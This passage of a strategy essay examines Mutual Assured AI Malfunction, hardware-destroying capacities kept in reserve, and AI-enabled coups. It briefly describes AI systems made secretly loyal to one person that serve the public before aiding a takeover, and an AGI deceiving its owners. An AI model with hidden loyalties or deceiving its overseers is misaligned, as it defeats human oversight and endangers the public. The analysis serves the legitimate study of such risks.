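In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect governments to choose the second way. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, but MAIM is meant to prevent a rival from getting the capability, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack.

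In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) of the Center for AI Safety respond to critics of the proposal. They argue that sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground, most laboratories have poor security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. States would start with milder interference and threaten harsher measures if the rival continued. The clearest reason to intervene would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human researchers.

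Under MAIM, a project's intentions matter little. Hendrycks and Khoja say that Russia would not be reassured by an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes, and that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. A laboratory that wanted only to upload fifty researchers could therefore be as much of a target as one that wanted to rule the world, if both needed the same AI. Anyone who plans a pivotal act with a very powerful AI has to get through a period when every rival government has a reason to wreck the project and nobody has yet benefited from it.

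Critics doubt that the threat would work. Hendrycks and Khoja report an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that halting a project is about as bad for a state as having it sabotaged, since it loses the project either way. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a state, rivals would stop nine attempts in ten, and each attempt took resources worth 5. Racing would still be worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, which is better than giving up. To deter this state, the rivals would have to stop more than 95% of attempts or make failure much worse for it.

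Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state that raced anyway. The state would have to spend heavily to protect its data centres, which would slow its research. If it ignored demands for transparency and negotiation as the sabotage got worse, its rivals could be confident that it was hostile.

Heavy security at a data centre isn't reliable evidence of aggression, because a careful project also needs excellent protection against theft. To a foreign government, measures that prevent theft look the same as measures that prevent sabotage. If rivals treat such protection as a sign of aggression, laboratories have to choose between being easy to rob and looking dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise part of this problem, since they recommend against protective measures that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Negotiation would help rivals distinguish a careful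 project from an aggressive one, provided the careful project had something it was willing to show them.

MAIM also depends on spies correctly judging how close a rival is to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold describes how this could go wrong. If China stockpiled chips for a nationwide cloud service, American officials might conclude that it was about to build superintelligence and attack needlessly. They might also miss a new kind of model that needed few chips. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that it had developed far more cheaply than its American competitors' best, partly through better algorithms. Spying also creates a risk of theft, because an agent who can check a rival's progress can often steal its methods.

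A frightened government would probably rather attack a harmless project than leave a dangerous one alone. Suppose a rival's dominance would be ten times as bad for it as a successful attack and its consequences. It should then attack whenever it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely. If it attacks at 20%, there is an 80% chance that the project was harmless. The rival can do the same calculation about the government and may decide to attack first.

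How much warning spies could give is also disputed. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft treaty, argues that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put it at months to years. They also think the inspections set up under MAIM could support earlier red lines with a wider margin of safety.

*Against racing to AGI* points out that destroying a data centre doesn't destroy what researchers have learned about algorithms, so sabotage can delay progress but probably can't stop it permanently. If laboratories became very hard to hack, missiles would be the only way left for rivals to attack them, and an attack based on a mistake could lead to nuclear war. Leaders also have to know about the threat, because otherwise they could pursue a line of research without realising that a rival considers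 it intolerable.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to such complaints that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They have a point, since governments already spy on and hack one another and would continue to do so without MAIM. MAIM should be judged against what they would otherwise do. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect governments to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects as they grasp the danger. Governments might then attack projects that they would previously have left alone. Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a route to enforceable agreements, which seems plausible, although a government that had just lost a data centre might be unwilling to sign one.

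Other RAND researchers would rather reduce the incentive to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient, so that a rival would gain less from attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. If a country could survive losing the AI race, it would have less reason to race or to bomb the winner. This wouldn't protect anyone from an unaligned AI, which would endanger the winner too.

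### A capacity kept in reserve

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch says that humanity should develop tools for destroying dangerous hardware, like the pulse devices in his later "AI immune system", for emergencies such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible country building one unsafely. A tool built for this purpose would do less damage to everything else than explosives would. He objects only to AGI developers planning to build such tools. Breaking into other people's property is already risky, and an AGI that planned or carried out the operation might be deceiving its owners.

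In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nick Bostrom considers the possibility that some future invention will make it easy for a small group, or even one person, to devastate civilisation. If so many people could do it that somebody eventually would, ordinary policing after the fact would be useless. Societies would need preventive policing good enough to stop almost anyone in time, which would probably mean watching everybody very closely. Bostrom suggests that they could build this capacity in advance and hold it in reserve, ready to expand quickly if such an invention appeared.

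People who build something like this have most of a pivotal capability but have postponed the decision to use it. They avoid the downsides of the act unless they turn out to need it, and they don't have to invent everything during an emergency. But the capacity has to be large enough and fast enough for the emergency it is meant for. For example, pulse devices that take three weeks to deploy won't stop an AI that copies itself around the world in an afternoon.

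Neighbouring countries would see the devices but not the owner's decision to hold them back, and a device that can disable a runaway data centre can also disable a radar station. These countries might build their own devices or try to destroy the owner's, for the same reasons that lead governments to sabotage an AI project. Joint ownership would reduce their fear. So would devices that physically couldn't work outside the owner's territory, but those would be no use against an irresponsible country elsewhere.

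Bostrom accepts that a system ready to watch everybody creates a danger of tyranny even if nobody means to switch it on. This danger lasts as long as the system does. If there is a 2% chance each year that the wrong people get control of it, the chance of this happening within thirty years is about 45%. Keeping such a system in reserve therefore makes more sense if the emergency is likely and close, or if its owners can dismantle it once the threat has passed.

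### The same abilities in a coup

The people who would misuse a powerful AI may already belong to the group that controls it. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. People who attempt coups have always needed many others to cooperate, and soldiers can refuse to fire or officials can refuse to carry out orders. AI systems that did these jobs would remove much of that protection, especially if their builders had made them loyal to one leader. That loyalty might be secret, and a system could serve the public for years before helping someone take over. A few people might also have sole access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

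Many of these abilities are the ones that people want for pivotal acts:

| Ability | Use against dangerous AI | Use in a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Disable a reckless laboratory's computers | Disable the army's communications |
| Surveillance | Find hidden groups of chips | Find opponents before they can organise |
| Swarms of robots | Destroy AI hardware | Do the work of soldiers who might refuse orders |
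| Persuasion | Win support for a ban on dangerous research | Win support for an illegal government |

A group that only wants to prevent a catastrophe might therefore build everything a less honest colleague needs to seize power. The leaders' good intentions don't remove this danger, because someone else could steal the system, inherit it or have secretly made it loyal to them. Pivotal acts that would reduce the risk from AI equally can differ greatly in how useful the capabilities they leave behind would be for a coup. A treatment that makes people smarter would be of little direct use, but fifty uploaded researchers could probably plan a coup very well.

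The usual protection is to require several people or institutions to agree before anyone can use a dangerous capability. Suppose each of three keyholders has a 5% chance of being willing to misuse it and an 80% chance of agreeing to use it in a real emergency. If all three had to agree, the chance of misuse would fall to about 1 in 8,000, but they would act in a real emergency only 51% of the time. If any two were enough, the chance of misuse would be 0.7%, and they would act in a real emergency 90% of the time.

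This makes requiring two of three keyholders look better than requiring one in both respects, but only if the keyholders decide independently. If all three take advice from copies of the same AI, and somebody has made that AI secretly loyal to one of them, that keyholder may in effect be able to decide alone.
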